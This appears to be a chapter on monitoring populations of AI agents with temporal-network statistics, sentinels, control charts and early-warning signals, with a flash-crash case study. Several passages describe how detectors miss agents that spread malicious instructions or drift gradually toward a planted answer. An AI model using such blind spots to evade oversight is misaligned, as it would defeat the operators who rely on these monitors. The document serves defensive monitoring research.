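Badie-Modiri, Karsai and Kivelä found a way to estimate the out-component of every event in a large log at once. Their program starts with the last event and works backwards. Each event can reach itself and everything its direct successors can reach, which the program has already worked out. Storing all these sets would take far too much memory, so the program uses a technique called HyperLogLog to store a small summary of each one.

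The technique gives each event a random string of bits. About one string in a thousand begins with ten zeros, so the longest run of opening zeros in a set roughly indicates how many different events it contains. The program splits each set into 1,024 groups, records the longest run in each and combines the results. To merge two sets, it keeps the longer run for each group, so an event that appears in both does not count twice. The typical error is 3.3%.

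On the 325 million phone calls, the program took between 85 and 106 minutes, depending on w. The researchers estimate that exact searches from every event would have taken between 21 and 1,695 years. The time saving can disappear for one-way events, because the program can't discard redundant links as it does for two-way calls. On the flight data with no waiting limit, the program took 235 minutes, compared with 138 for the exact method. A message log with long-lasting influence also has one-way events and effectively no waiting limit. The summaries give only the size of a set, not its members, so an investigator who needs names must still run an exact search from the suspicious event, which usually takes little computation for a single event.

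### How long influence lasts in an agent

Doctors can measure how long an infection typically lasts, but nobody has a comparable figure for how long an agent stays influenced. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory may lose an instruction within minutes, while one that writes notes to itself can act on the same instruction months later. A shared file can influence an agent that reads it long after the agent that wrote it has shut down.

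The cautious choice for such agents is to set no waiting limit, but then almost every agent in a long, busy log can reach almost every other, which gives an investigator little help. If the operator knows when an agent's memory was cleared, ending paths through that agent at that moment makes more sense than applying the same w to every agent. An analyst with records of file access can also treat a shared file as a member of the network with no waiting limit, and keep a shorter limit for the agents.

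Clock time may be the wrong unit, since an agent can sit idle overnight and resume with its memory intact. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, measured distance in stages of work instead. They used records from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents such as a web surfer and a coder, to fit a linear model of how variation in one stage's output carries over to later stages. They then removed one stage's input within the model and calculated how much the later output changed. For stages where a failure occurred, the average influence of an input was 0.40 from one stage earlier, 0.25 from two, 0.22 from three and 0.13 from four.

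That decline gives some support for a limit of a few steps, but the figures come from a model, not from rerunning the agents without the input. The averages also hide large differences within the same system, where an input's influence on the final answer ranged from below 0.1 to about 1.1. A strict limit would treat a trivial remark and a decisive instruction alike. Badie-Modiri and colleagues suggest replacing it with a probability of passing influence on, which could fall with time, and averaging over many random versions of the event graph.

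Because one event graph covers every w, an analyst can also show how the set of agents reached depends on w. In the example log, A's first message reaches only B when w is below 2 minutes, B and C when w is at least 2 but below 20 minutes, and all three other agents when w is 20 minutes or more. If the set stays the same over a wide range of w, the exact choice within that range hardly matters.

### Possible influence and actual influence

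Reachability gives only an upper limit on influence. With no waiting limit, A's first message could have influenced six of the seven later messages in the example, but it may have influenced none of them. If w is too short, reachability is not even an upper limit, because a memory that lasts longer than w can carry influence to agents that the event graph shows as unreachable.

Among language-model agents, possible influence can greatly exceed actual influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examines Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and finds that agents interacted extensively but largely did not change in response to one another, and that no lasting centres of influence formed. With so much interaction, a log of the site probably contains a great many time-respecting paths, most of which carried little influence.

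Errors can also stop partway along a path. Zhang and colleagues looked at runs in which an agent received a faulty result from another and corrected it. An event graph would show a path through the correcting agent to every agent that later used its work, even though the error went no further.

An operator who wants to know whether influence occurred needs evidence beyond reachability. Reading the messages may be enough, and rerunning the agents without the suspicious message is a more direct test where the system allows it. Statistical measures such as transfer entropy, which tests whether one agent's past helps predict another's next actions, can estimate influence from the log alone. Operators can use reachability to narrow down which agents and messages to examine with these more demanding methods.

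### Choosing which agents to watch

An operator who can't inspect every agent closely may still be able to watch a few. Epidemiologists call this sentinel surveillance, and they test selected people, hospitals or farms to notice an outbreak early. A good sentinel has large in-components, meaning that a spread can reach it from many starting points. *Temporal Cascade Model for Analyzing Spread in Evolving Networks* (2022) applies this idea by picking the set of sentinels with the largest expected "reverse spread".

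Suppose that a harmful instruction first appears in one of the eight messages in the example log, that every agent passes it on in all its later messages, and that a watched agent catches it on arrival. With no waiting limit, the four possible sentinels do very differently:

| Agent watched | Starting messages caught, out of 8 | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 minute |
| B | 4 | 8 minutes |
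| C | 6 | 10 minutes |
| D | 6 | 26 minutes |

C and D catch the most, but A is much faster. Holme (2018), in *Objective measures for sentinel surveillance in network epidemiology*, found the same conflict when he simulated outbreaks on 38 records of human contact. He compared how often a sentinel catches an outbreak, how quickly it does so when it succeeds, and how soon the outbreak is either caught or dies out. Under some conditions, the measures gave nearly opposite rankings of people. An operator therefore has to decide first whether a late alarm would still be useful.

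Holme also found that the best guide to who would make a good sentinel was a person's number of contacts for small outbreaks and, for large ones, the share of the network that could reach the person along time-respecting paths. But static and temporal networks led to similar conclusions overall, and he judged that timing mattered little for this problem.

Simple rules do nearly as well as elaborate ones in other studies too. *Outbreak detection for temporal contact data* (Sterchi, Sarasua and colleagues, 2021) simulated millions of outbreaks on records of sexual contacts among 13,769 people. It chose sentinels one at a time, each time adding the person who caught the most outbreaks that the others had missed. This method always catches at least 63% as many outbreaks as the best possible set of the same size. The 200 people it chose caught about 52% of outbreaks, while the 200 people with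 the most partners caught about 49%. These figures come from choosing and testing sentinels on the same year of contacts. Sentinels chosen from earlier years did worse, and agent populations may change much faster than this one.

The direction of contact made more difference. Sterchi and colleagues also studied transports of pigs between Swiss farms. Farms that received animals from many others were the best sentinels for detecting outbreaks, while farms that sent animals to many others were the best for limiting outbreak size. The equivalents among AI agents would be an agent that collects reports and an agent that hands out work, respectively. *Efficient sentinel surveillance strategies for preventing epidemics on networks* (Colman, Holme and colleagues, 2019) also recommends choosing sentinels from different parts of a network that divides into separate groups, because the best-connected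 members may all be close together.

When nobody has a map of the network, a simple alternative is to pick people at random and monitor their friends, who tend to have more connections than they do. *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks* (Christakis and Fowler, 2010) tested this during a flu outbreak at Harvard College in 2009. Flu reached the friends about two weeks earlier than it reached randomly chosen students, according to *Optimizing sentinel surveillance in temporal network epidemiology* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2017).

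Bai and colleagues tested whether timing could improve on this method. They chose sentinels from the first three quarters of each record and simulated outbreaks on the rest. In a university's email network, watching 10% of accounts gave a lead of 1,157 seconds over the whole population when the sentinels were random contacts of random people. Choosing each person's most frequent contact raised the lead to 2,119 seconds, but choosing the most recent contact lowered it to 706. On two other real networks, the three methods gave similar results. Each email figure is an average over only ten simulated outbreaks, so these differences are uncertain.

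Some of the lead may come from higher activity alone. *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues, 2014) applied the friend method to Twitter. The accounts that randomly chosen users followed adopted 32 popular hashtags an average of 7.1 days earlier than the users did. But the followed accounts also posted almost three times as often, which would give them a head start even if nothing spread from person to person. To allow for this, the researchers took 24 new hashtags and shuffled the times when people used them. The real lead fell outside the range in the shuffled data for about 65% of these hashtags, while higher activity could explain the lead for the rest.

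Sentinels have had mixed results among language-model agents. Zhang and colleagues tried to find the stage where a failed task first went wrong. On Magentic-One, observing a well-chosen 10% of stages worked as well as observing all of them, though the method found the right stage only 39% of the time even when it observed every stage. On BFCL, a set of tasks with chains of tool calls, it needed to observe a much larger share of the stages. In a third system, leaving out either of two agents improved the results because their outputs obscured the signs of failure.

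This kind of monitoring still depends on content. Zhang and colleagues' method uses the output of each observed stage, and an operator needs some way to recognise a malicious instruction or a false claim when it reaches a watched agent. The network can help the operator choose which agents to watch, but counting each agent's contacts is often nearly as good for this as a full analysis of time-respecting paths.

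## Turning a measurement into an alarm

A motif count or burstiness score can trigger an alarm only once an operator has decided which values are abnormal. The operator can do this by comparing the measured value with values from randomised versions of the same log or from the system's own past.

### Null models

A null model is a randomised version of the data that keeps some features and destroys others. The analyst shuffles the log many times, repeats the measurement on each shuffled copy and checks how often the result is at least as high as in the real log. *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) describes how researchers compare them using z-scores. A z-score is the real value minus the average of the shuffled values, divided by their standard deviation.

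A high z-score shows that the pattern depends on something the shuffle destroyed, so the analyst has to know exactly what that was. Gauvin, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized reference models for temporal networks*, worked this out for the shuffles they found in the literature. The existing names were little help, since researchers had at least nine for swapping timestamps and had given some names to several different methods. Four shuffles are especially relevant to agent logs:

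| Shuffle | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Give every message a new random time | Number of messages between each pair | All timing, including the daily cycle |
| Swap timestamps between messages | Number of messages between each pair; total activity at each moment | Each agent's own rhythm; bursts within a pair; the order of messages |
| Swap partners between messages in the same time step | Each agent's activity at each moment | Who deals with whom, including regular partnerships |
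| Shift each pair's whole record by a random amount | Gaps between a pair's messages | The timing of pairs relative to one another; the daily cycle |

The eight-message log from earlier sections contains one cycle within five minutes (A writes to B, B to C and C to A). An analyst can check whether that is surprising by shuffling the timestamps at random. Only two groups of three timestamps are close enough together for a cycle (minutes 1, 3 and 4, and minutes 20, 21 and 22). Each group has a 5 in 112 chance of receiving three messages that form a cycle in the right order, so about 9% of shuffled logs contain one. If each agent instead keeps its sending times and writes to a random receiver, the figure is about 7%. At these rates, one cycle in a log this short is weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

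Swapping partners is the best of these shuffles for separating coordination from a shared schedule. Suppose half of a company's agents work during the day and half at night. Swapping timestamps keeps the company's total activity at each hour, but moves many of the day agents' messages into the night. The real log will then have more triangles among day agents than the shuffled logs do, simply because those agents work at the same time. Swapping partners keeps each agent's activity the same at every moment, so a shared schedule cannot explain any extra triangles that remain.

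Gauvin and colleagues review a study of phone records in which about 80% of bursts of calls and texts took place between a single pair of people. When the researchers shuffled whom each caller contacted but kept the times the same, the share fell to about 20%. The timing of callers' activity therefore could not explain most of these bursts, which were probably conversations.

Swapping partners breaks up legitimate partnerships, so a coder that always reports to the same manager will look unusual. The analyst can reduce this problem by swapping partners only among agents with the same role, or by keeping the partners and swapping timestamps only within the same hour. Swapping partners also can't reveal agents that coordinate when they act, because it preserves the timing of every action. To look for that coordination, an analyst could shift each agent's record by a random number of whole days,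 which keeps each agent's daily rhythm but breaks any match between agents on particular days. Even a real match could have a harmless cause, such as an outage that affected all the agents.

### Alarms over time

A control chart compares each new measurement with earlier ones. The operator might plot cycles as a share of all motifs every hour, calculate the mean and standard deviation over a reference period, and raise an alarm when a new value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of checks will raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or about one false alarm every 15 days for an hourly chart.

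Change-point tests look for a lasting shift in the data. One of the oldest, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), takes each value's deviation from the mean, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If a measurement rises permanently by one standard deviation, the control chart above takes about 44 checks on average to raise an alarm, while a CUSUM with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations takes about ten.

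These methods need a good description of normal behaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect failing agents and finds that operators must recalibrate it for every deployment. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that the classic methods often assume a known or simple distribution before the change, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. It instead proposes a program that bets on how new data will differ from a calibration set. If nothing has changed, the program should not make money on average, so it raises an alarm when its winnings pass a threshold.

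An operator can make any of these alarms faster by accepting more false ones. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on agents that learn to work together. A more sensitive setting detected changes earlier, but it also raised many more false alarms before a change and gave repeated alarms after it.

Changes in who interacts with whom may also take longer to detect than changes in volume. *Conditional Entropy of Heat Diffusion on Temporal Networks* (2026) tested a method on simulated networks in which either the amount of activity or the grouping of members changed. The method could detect both, but when only the grouping changed, it needed a longer window and located the change less precisely. If agents form a new clique without sending more messages, an alarm based on message volume will miss it, and one based on network structure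 may detect it late.

### When normal behaviour drifts

Agents learn, receive new tools and switch to new models, so a description of normal behaviour goes out of date. Coding teams can also behave quite differently from one run to the next on the same task, so a single run is a poor baseline. Two related works try to detect changes in groups of agents despite these problems. Both track what agents answer but don't measure who contacts whom.

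*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) simulated 99 members of the US Congress. Each agent used the same language model and drew on one politician's tweets up to a given date. At each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, every agent answered 100 questions about public health, 100 about general politics and 100 about sweets, 25 times each. Bridgeford and Helm converted the answers into vectors and placed all the agents at all dates on one map, where agents with similar answers are close together.

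One test for whether an agent changed between two dates measures how far it moved on the map. The test then pools the agent's answers from both dates, divides them at random into two sets and measures the distance between the sets. Repeating the random split gives a null model, which shows the distances to expect if the agent had not changed. In simulations, the test wrongly reported a change 5–10% of the time, although its nominal false-positive rate was 5%.

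On the health questions, the largest shifts clustered around the first two years of COVID-19. The rank correlation between the size of a shift and its closeness to the middle of that period was 0.51, compared with 0.34 for general politics and 0.01 for sweets. This is reasonable evidence that the method can detect the effect of a real event. But the test found changes on all three sets of questions, including the one about sweets, and it cannot distinguish ordinary drift from a problem. The simulated politicians did not talk to one another, so any effects of interaction came from the real politicians' tweets.

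*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies the same kind of map to agents that interact. Five agents asked one another questions and stored the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. The paper reduces the state of the whole group at each step to one number and plots it on a control chart.

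With limits based on steps 100 to 300, the chart repeatedly raised false alarms later, when the agents were only learning. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps avoided most of them. This adaptive chart also detected an agent that abruptly began giving a planted answer, but it mostly failed to detect one that changed gradually, because the limits moved along with the agent's influence.

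A chart of motif shares or burstiness would have this weakness too. Helm and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an adaptive chart can detect a lasting shift only until its reference window has filled with shifted values. After that, its alarm rate returns to the false-alarm rate. A CUSUM that takes its baseline from recent data has the same problem, while one with a fixed baseline counts legitimate drift toward an alarm. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary. An operator could use an adaptive chart for urgent alarms and compare the system with an old, trusted baseline at regular reviews, where a person can judge whether the accumulated change is legitimate.

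Neither method is ready to give early warnings. The control-chart study built its map from all time steps at once, so each point depended partly on later data. Questioning agents can take a lot of computing time, about 126 hours on a high-end graphics processor for the simulated politicians, and a shop has no way to put hundreds of test questions to its customers' agents. Measuring the timing of interactions and the connections between agents requires only a log, which is a practical advantage even where answers would be more informative.

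### Many tests and rare failures

An alarm that seems strict for one test can become useless when a program runs it all day. Suppose that an operator counts all 36 types of three-event motif every hour and raises an alarm when any count is high enough to occur by chance only 1% of the time. On a day when nothing is wrong, the expected number of false alarms is:

36 × 24 × 0.01 = 8.64

If the counts were independent, about 30% of hours would have at least one false alarm. But a single burst of messages can raise many counts at once, so false alarms will tend to cluster, though they will still average 8.6 a day.

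The simplest correction is to divide the 1% level by 36. This reduces the average to about one false alarm every four days, but it makes weak patterns harder to detect. It also requires more computation, because showing that a count would occur by chance less than once in 3,600 times takes at least 3,600 shuffled logs, or an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Watching agents individually produces even more false alarms. With 1,000 agents and one hourly control chart for each, the 0.27% rate gives about 65 a day.

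Rare failures cause another problem, even for a detector that runs only one test. Suppose an operator divides a log into 100,000 windows, of which 10 contain a failure. The detector catches 87% of bad windows and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, rates taken from a benchmark test of a graph-based detector.

| | Windows | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 87% | About 9 |
| Good | 99,990 | 5% | About 5,000 |

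About one alarm in 576 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst would need more than 800 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one good window in 11,000 while still catching 87% of the bad ones.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would leave about eight real alarms and 250 false ones. A network-based detector could therefore be useful for choosing which messages to read, even if its own alarms are mostly false. Combining two detectors would help much less if both reacted to busy hours.

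### Warning signs before a tipping point

All the alarms so far need either examples of normal behaviour or a specific pattern to look for. The theory of tipping points offers more general warning signs. As some systems approach a sudden change, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) explains that the recovery rate falls to zero at the tipping point, so fluctuations grow and successive measurements become more alike.

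A backlog of tasks shows why. Suppose that a fraction a of any excess backlog remains from one minute to the next, and new random disturbances arrive every minute. The correlation between backlogs in successive minutes is then a, and the variance of the backlog is 1/(1 − a²) times that of the disturbances.

| a | Time for half the excess to clear | Variance compared with the disturbances |
|---|---|---|
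| 0.5 | 1 minute | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 7 minutes | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 minutes | 50 times |

An operator could watch for rising variance and correlation without knowing what was pushing the system towards overload. The approach might also work for cascades, since small cascades last longer as a network nears the threshold for large ones. *Human Values Matter* (2026) already uses correlation over time to judge whether simulated communities of language-model agents are closer to a tipping point, but giving a timely warning about a particular community is harder.

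Recent evidence from beehives is discouraging. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) showed that mathematical models of a bee colony have a tipping point with critical slowing down. But a year of simulated data gave no lasting statistically significant warning, and even with much longer records the signs took about 1,600 days to become detectable. The researchers then examined temperature records from ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation.

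They scored each sign by its AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing colony shows a stronger warning than a randomly chosen surviving one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Sign | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives are too few for precise figures, but the simplest measurement did best on both sets of readings. For an overloaded team of agents, the equivalent would be the length of the backlog. An operator should check whether that gives enough warning on its own before adding variance and correlation.

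There are also more general reasons for doubt. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that some systems change abruptly without slowing down first, while others slow down without any abrupt change. A malicious instruction that suddenly enters an agent network is a shock, and the theory gives no reason to expect a warning before it. Agent populations also have a great many variables, and *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when many variables interact, the classic signs may appear only very close to the tipping point.

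Studying past collapses can make warning signs seem more reliable than they are. A stable system can collapse by chance, and according to *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), such collapses can produce the same statistical patterns as an approach to a tipping point. Rising variance before a known collapse therefore doesn't show that rising variance predicts collapse. In simulations in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance alarm set to catch 90% of transitions had a false-alarm rate of 49%. Researchers disagree about whether similar warning signals work in financial markets.

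Controlled experiments give these signs some support. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) studied a heated device that begins to oscillate loudly once the heater power passes a certain level. The signs gave no false warnings when the power stayed below that level, but the warning time shrank as the power rose faster. Agent logs might also avoid one of the beehive study's main difficulties, because a busy system can produce thousands of measurements an hour. The signs therefore seem most promising for slow overload in a system that an operator can measure often and test safely.

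Another reply is that even a poor warning can be worth having if responding takes little effort. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still help a beekeeper. But the alert they examined used falling mean temperature, so their result is not evidence for variance or correlation as warning signs. With the 20-minute readings, the alert went off for all five colonies that collapsed and all five that survived.

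The cost of responding determines how many false alarms an operator can accept. If only one alarm in 576 is real, responding to every alarm pays for itself only if preventing one failure saves more than 576 times the cost of one response. Delaying some purchases for a minute might be cheap enough, while shutting down a whole shopping service probably would not be.

### Scoring lead time

A useless detector can appear to give plenty of warning. The motif alarm goes off falsely 8.6 times a day, so on average its last false alarm will come less than three hours before any given failure. Someone who measures the time from the last alarm to each failure could report this as nearly three hours of lead time.

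To score an alarm fairly, researchers have to set the rules before looking at the failures. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for conversations with language models. It sets the alarm threshold using only conversations without a change, and the threshold must keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. An alarm before the change counts as false, and a detection must come within 33 turns after the change. An early warning must also come before the alarm based on the model's accuracy, and this must hold across different models.

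The same approach would work for agent populations, with a few additions. A detector should use only data that would have been available at the time, and the recorded time of an alarm should include delays in collecting and processing the log. The evaluation should also limit how long before a failure an alarm still counts, because otherwise an unrelated alarm from last month could count as a success. Missed failures should stay in the results with no lead time, because leaving them out would give a high average lead time to a detector that catches one slow failure very early and misses everything else.

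The lead time an alarm needs to give depends on how long the response takes. Suppose that a failure causes harm at noon, a message-count alarm goes off at 11:50, and a motif alarm goes off at 11:40. If the operator needs 15 minutes to investigate and pause the agents, only the motif alarm could prevent the harm. Either alarm would be early enough for a five-minute response, but both would be too late for one that takes half an hour. The most useful score for comparing detectors is therefore the share of failures for which an alarm leaves enough time to respond.

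## Trading records and the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This "flash crash" is unusually useful for studying interacting programs because the exchange where it began recorded the buyer and seller in every trade, so researchers could see who traded with whom before, during and after the crash.

### The afternoon of 6 May

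Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 stock index.

Markets were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 pm, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market were worth $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion early that morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. It sold the 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The last time the company made a sale this large, it traded partly by hand and with some attention to price, and the first 75,000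 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

| Eastern time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little, are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of these contracts. The price falls 3% in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
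| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilises and soon starts to recover. |
| 2:51 | The sell program stops, with prices rising rapidly. |

The sell program's volume target created a feedback loop. As high-frequency traders passed contracts around, volume rose, so the program sold faster. But much of that volume came from traders reselling the same contracts, not from more people wanting to buy.

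A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically when prices moved too far, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. Some sell orders could be filled only against "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers post only to meet a duty to quote. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

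### What the account records showed

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3–6 May, along with the buyer's and seller's account numbers. It classifies 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May as high-frequency traders because those 16 had made the most trades on the previous three days while holding few contracts.

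In the last 15 seconds before the pause, these 16 accounts did about 49% of the trading. Many of their sales were to one another, which the researchers call a "hot potato" effect. Their combined position changed by less than 1% of the volume they traded.

The 2017 journal version of Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* tests whether the high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour. Their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The paper also estimates how these holdings responded, second by second, to recent price changes. While prices were falling on 6 May, only one of the estimated responses differed significantly from its usual value. An alarm that compared these traders' holdings with their past holdings would therefore probably not have gone off. The crash is a good example of an emergent failure, because trading rules that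 had worked in a calm market did damage when combined with a very large sale.

Some details remain in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the large seller never submitted orders designed to execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were designed to do so. Other researchers can't easily check the account-level findings because the data are confidential and the CFTC closed academic access to them after the first results came out.

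### Cycles and back-and-forth trades

Contracts that pass around a small group of accounts should produce many back-and-forth trades between pairs, and many cycles in which a third account sells to the first. Kirilenko and colleagues did not count temporal motifs such as these, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The average trade was about five contracts, so the last 15 seconds before the pause contained roughly 11,000 trades, about 40 times the average rate of the previous three days. The extra volume alone would have raised three-event motif counts about 64,000-fold (40 cubed), but a plain count of trades would also have risen sharply.

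The share of trades in which both sides are high-frequency traders is a fairer measure. High-frequency traders normally did about 34% of the trading, so if buyers and sellers met at random, they would be on both sides of about 12% of trades (0.34 × 0.34). If they did 49% of the trading, the figure would be 24%. The share could therefore double without any change in how traders found each other. Random matching is a reasonable starting point for the E-mini, because traders are anonymous and the exchange matches orders by price and time of arrival.

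To show that knowing who traded with whom adds information, an analyst would need to find more cycles in the real log than in copies with the trading partners swapped. Even then, a simpler measure might work as well. Dividing the change in the group's holdings by its trading volume reveals the hot-potato effect and requires only each account's purchases and sales.

A surge in cycles would also have come late. The high-frequency traders were net buyers in the first ten minutes, and the hot-potato effect was strongest in the last 15 seconds before the pause, when the price had already fallen by at least 3%. An alarm based on this surge would have given the exchange at most 15 seconds of warning before the pause. The shortage of buy orders was visible by 2:30, two minutes before the sell program started and 11 minutes before the steepest part of the fall. An exchange can measure this shortage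 without knowing who trades with whom. But researchers chose this one afternoon because it ended in a crash, so it doesn't show how often buy orders run short without a crash.

### What trading networks predict

The best evidence that trading networks contain advance information comes from August 2009, a quieter month. In *Trading Networks* (2017), Adamic, Brunetti and colleagues analysed 7.2 million E-mini trades made that month by 31,585 accounts. They divided the trades into 12,032 consecutive groups of 600, which lasted about 41 seconds on average. Within each group, they drew a link from each seller to every buyer that seller traded with, ignoring prices, quantities and repeat trades.

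| Measure | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | Inequality in the number of partners among buyers, minus the same among sellers; near 1 if one buyer dominates, near −1 if one seller does | 0.00 |
| Assortativity index | High if traders with many partners deal mostly with traders who have few | 0.04 |
| Clustering | How often two partners of the same trader also trade with each other | 0.05 |
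| Largest strongly connected component | Share of traders in the largest group where links lead from every member to every other | 0.09 |

The last measure is the closest to a count of cycles, because every member can reach every other only if the links form cycles. But it ignores the order of the 600 trades, so some of its paths go from a later trade to an earlier one.

Adamic and colleagues then tested for Granger causality. One series "Granger-causes" a second if adding its past values to the second's own past improves predictions of the second. It need not be a cause in the ordinary sense. The network measures together helped predict trading volume and duration (the time taken to complete 600 trades), but neither volume nor duration helped predict the network measures as a group. The network measures and returns helped predict each other, as did the network measures and volatility.

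The trading network's structure changed before trading volume did, which supports the case for network monitoring. Adamic and colleagues conclude that regulators would gain from monitoring network statistics, but the size of the gain is much less clear. The tests report only statistical significance, and with 12,032 observations, a very small improvement in prediction can be significant. One regression that does report its fit explains about 3% of the variation in returns, using the time of day and the centrality of the seven largest traders in the same period and the three before it.

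To help show where the results come from, the researchers simulated a market of traders who place random orders and have no memory. Centralisation had a correlation of 0.61 with returns in the same period, close to the 0.68 in the real market, but there was little sign that either predicted the other. Order matching can therefore explain much of the same-period correlation without any strategy. A big buyer who works through many sell orders has many partners and also pushes the price up.

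The second comparison kept each trader's number of purchases and sales but assigned the partners at random. Almost all the correlations disappeared, as did the predictions. This suggests that the choice of partner matters. But the result is odd for centralisation, which depends only on how many partners each trader has, because random reassignment should leave that number nearly unchanged. The paper doesn't print the figures for the reassigned networks, so readers can't work out why this happened.

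There was no crash in August 2009, and a lead that is useful on a normal day might be much too short during a crash. The tests used the previous 12 networks, which normally cover about eight minutes. At the rate of trading just before the pause on 6 May 2010, the 600 trades that make up one network took about 0.8 seconds, so 12 networks would cover about ten seconds.

In *Trading networks and liquidity provision* (2014), Cohen-Cole, Kirilenko and Patacchini modelled how far a trading network amplifies and spreads a shock. Their earlier working paper, *Are Networks Priced?*, reports that network spillovers explain as much as 90% of the variation in individual returns. That figure describes how traders' returns are related and doesn't measure how well anyone could forecast a crash.

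*Investigating Competition in Financial Markets* (2017) notes that most empirical work tracks summary statistics like those above, while statistical models of the network itself are rare. One of the few is a 2015 model by Betancourt and colleagues for detecting when the structure of trading changes. It follows *Modelling and prediction of financial trading networks* (Betancourt, Rodríguez and Boyd, 2013), which modelled sequences of networks among traders of natural gas futures.

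### VPIN and its critics

The best-known proposed warning signal for the flash crash is VPIN (volume-synchronised probability of informed trading), which does not use a network. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) applied it to the crash in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*. The idea is that one-sided trading may come from people who know more than the market makers, and that market makers who keep losing to them will eventually withdraw.

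To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into N consecutive "buckets" of equal volume V, and estimates how much of each bucket came from eager buyers (B) and how much from eager sellers (S):

VPIN = Σ |B − S| / (N × V)

If every bucket is 70% buying and 30% selling, VPIN is 0.4. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was abnormally high in the hours before the crash and reached a record just before it began.

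Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash. They also found that it predicted short-run volatility poorly, and that its apparent success came mainly from a mechanical link with the pace of trading.

The link arises from how VPIN separates buying from selling. Easley and colleagues inferred the split from the price change over each short interval, such as a minute, rather than classifying each trade. A price fall of one standard deviation counts as 84% selling and 16% buying. If a bucket takes ten minutes to fill, rises and falls partly cancel, but if heavy trading fills it in one minute, nothing cancels and the imbalance looks larger, regardless of the actual mix of buying and selling. Andersen and Bondarenko later classified the trades accurately and found that VPIN then behaved in the opposite way.

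Easley and colleagues replied that some of the measures their critics tested were different from theirs. But the critics' main comparison is still the right one. They found that VPIN did not improve predictions of volatility once they controlled for trading intensity and volatility. A network measure should have to pass the same test, and raw motif counts could fail it for the same reason.

### Self-exciting processes and the branching ratio

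Seismologists use self-exciting processes, in which each event makes others more likely for a while, to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the version named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, the expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The sum runs over all earlier events, and φ(t − tᵢ) is the amount that an event at time tᵢ adds to the rate at time t. The area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of events that one event directly triggers.

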